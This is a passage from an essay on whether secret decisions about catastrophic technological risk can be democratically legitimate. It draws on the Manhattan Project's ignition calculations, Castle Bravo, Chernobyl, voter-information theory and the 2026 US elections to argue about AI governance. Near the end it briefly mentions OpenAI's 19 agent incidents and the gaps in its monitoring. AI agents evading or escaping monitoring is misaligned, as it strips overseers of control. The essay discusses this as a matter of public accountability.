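Wiescher and Langanke date the physicists' written report to the year after the Trinity test, although Häggström tells the story as if it came before. Teller and his co-authors found that heated air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. They also noted that the margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, well beyond what the bombs then under consideration could reach. Their call for further work could not have stopped Trinity. It was advice about the larger bombs still to come, and the public could not read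 it because the report was classified.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the scientists credit for checking whether the bomb was safe. But he objects that nobody outside the project reviewed their work, that they wanted the bomb for their country and so had a motive to believe it was safe, and that one nation should arguably not have decided for humanity whether the checking was thorough enough. He supports this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of five megatons and got three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

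*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, a blog essay, answers Ord by pointing out that some of the best physicists of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together. This is a good reply to the charge that the physicists were careless, but a weaker one to the complaint that they reviewed only one another's work.

The Manhattan Project was a deep secret to most Americans, although it employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It was a shallow secret to Harry Truman. In 1943, as a senator investigating waste in war spending, Truman asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war told him it was secret, and he dropped the inquiry. Because he knew enough to ask, he could have refused to drop it. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere was a deeper secret, because many people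 who knew about the bomb had never heard of that fear.

This secrecy had a real justification. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller chose research on a new weapon as his example of something a government might properly hide, and *The Many Faces of Secrecy* takes this to imply that only something like an emergency could justify a secret law. The country was at war, and most voters would probably have approved of hiding a weapons program from Germany. They are much less likely to have thought they were also letting a few physicists and officers decide whether to risk the atmosphere. The project's leaders could not have asked the public without alerting the enemy, but they could have told a few senators. They could also, as Ord suggests, have asked a separate team of physicists to argue that the test was unsafe.

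Ord also recounts Albert Speer's recollection that Werner Heisenberg would not promise Germany's leaders that a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. An elected government and a dictatorship handled this one question similarly, with a handful of men discussing it privately in each country.

The wartime defense also depended on there being a race with Germany. Einstein, who had signed the letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. AI developers and officials make a similar argument about China. Voters asked to accept secrecy because of a race need honest information about how close it is, and the people best placed to provide that information are often those who want the secrecy.

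### Ill-informed voters and trusted experts

A skeptic could reply that voters know little about most of what governments do, so if ignorance made decisions illegitimate, few tax laws would be legitimate. Anthony Downs explained in 1957 that this ignorance is rational because one vote almost never decides an election, so studying policy is rarely worth a person's time.

Dahl's criterion answers part of this objection, because citizens who ignore available information have still had the opportunity to learn. Voters can also manage with very little information if it is the right kind, which answers the rest. In 1988 Californians faced five competing ballot measures on insurance reform. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles and found that those who knew few details, but knew which side the insurance industry was on, voted much like those who had studied the measures.

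False signals can still mislead people who rely on such shortcuts. AI companies also send more confusing signals than the insurers did. OpenAI opposed California's safety law and later asked for a stronger one, so a voter can't easily tell what an AI company's support for a bill means. A researcher who gives up shares to say she is frightened sends a clearer signal, because she probably wouldn't give them up to say something she didn't believe. Voters who know less depend more on honest signals like this.

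A different objection is that experts should decide, as they do for aircraft and medicines. Christiano thinks citizens may leave the means to experts, so long as citizens choose the aims. Pozen's example of the difficulty is a public health agency that discovers a new virus and says nothing for fear of causing panic. Its staff know more than anyone about how the virus might spread, but they have no special skill in deciding whether avoiding panic is worth more than giving people the chance to protect themselves. If they tell neither the White House nor Congress, they settle that question alone.

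Compton may have done something similar. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. But if somebody did choose that limit, it allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, and physics cannot show that this is the right number. Experts may well be right, but as Estlund argues, that does not give them the authority to decide.

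Legislators can legitimately hand a decision to experts if they choose the experts, set the aims and can replace anyone who does the job badly. Britain's AI Security Institute roughly fits that description. The staff of a frontier developer do not, since no legislature appointed them and many hold shares in the company whose product they are judging. Delegation also increases the need for candor, because legislators who don't examine the evidence themselves are less able to tell when experts mislead them.

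### People who cannot vote where the companies are

About 3% of the people alive today can vote in American elections. Everyone else, the Norwegian included, bears the risk without a vote.

Pozen observes that, in law and democratic theory, a government has a weaker duty to inform foreigners than its own citizens, even when the secret affects the foreigners more. The all-affected principle, to which Wong refers, instead gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Castle Bravo shows why many people find this principle attractive. Its fallout reached people on Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote in the country that exploded the bomb.

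If the all-affected principle is right, and everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, candor cannot make an American decision about AI democratically legitimate for the Norwegian, because she would still have no say however much she knew. If the principle is wrong, she may have no democratic complaint. Either way, her claim to information has to rest on something other than democratic legitimacy. Wong separates the legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification owed to each person on whom it imposes a serious risk, and the Norwegian has a claim to that justification wherever she votes.

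States have accepted a duty of this kind before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once if radiation from an accident there may reach them. The duty depends on who might be harmed, so it also protects people who can't vote in the country where the accident happens. A similar agreement on AI would have obliged someone to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal well before September.

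Keeping a developer's disclosures confidential hurts people more if they cannot vote for the officials who receive them. California's officials answer to Californians and need not pass a report on to anyone in Norway. Public disclosure reaches Norwegians directly and gives their government information it can raise with Washington.

### The elections of November 2026

Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed. Americans voted on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation led to wide news coverage of the odds of extinction.

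Voters had no choice about that risk on the ballot. They elected the whole House and about a third of the Senate, but President Trump, who had rejected calls for more oversight, was not up for election. The local measures on data centers did not give voters that choice either, since the campaigns were mostly about other grievances.

Even voters who cared a great deal about AI had to choose a candidate with views on many other subjects. The result of such a vote can misrepresent what voters think about each subject, as a paradox named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski shows. Suppose that voters care equally about AI, taxes and immigration. One fifth agree with party A on AI and taxes, another fifth on AI and immigration, and another fifth on taxes and immigration. The remaining two fifths agree with party B on everything. If people vote for the party they agree with on more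 issues, party A wins by 60% to 40%. Yet 60% of voters prefer party B on each issue, including AI. An election therefore shows what voters think about AI only if AI matters to them much more than anything else on the ballot, so Häggström has good reason to ask that it be central.

The voters were not well informed either. By election day they could have read about OpenAI's 19 agent incidents and the gaps in its monitoring, but the weaknesses in cryptography and the administration's quiet blocking of unreleased models became public only after the vote. People who voted against the president's party for ignoring AI were partly mistaken about what the government was doing, and so were people who voted for it because it left the companies alone.

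Under the *Brady* standard, the next question is whether the missing facts would have changed the result. They probably would have changed few races, if any, because voters were also weighing so many other issues. The winners therefore have the ordinary authority of elected legislators, including the power to regulate AI or leave it alone. But nobody can fairly describe the vote as public approval of a risk of extinction.

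Häggström may be asking for more than legitimacy requires. A Congress elected mostly on other issues could still make a legitimate decision about AI if it held open hearings, compelled companies to produce their results and voted on the record. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that requiring disclosure is rarely enough and proposes adversarial practices for checking unjustified secrecy. A hearing with hostile questions is an obvious example, and Congress can hold one without waiting for an election.

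Still, his demand is not utopian. Before Ireland voted on abortion in 2018, an assembly of 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. The country then held a referendum on that subject alone, and about two thirds voted for change. A question about AI would be harder to put on a ballot paper, and witnesses who could speak freely would be harder to find. The Irish assembly could call doctors who had nothing to lose by answering, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and some have signed promises not to criticize their employers.
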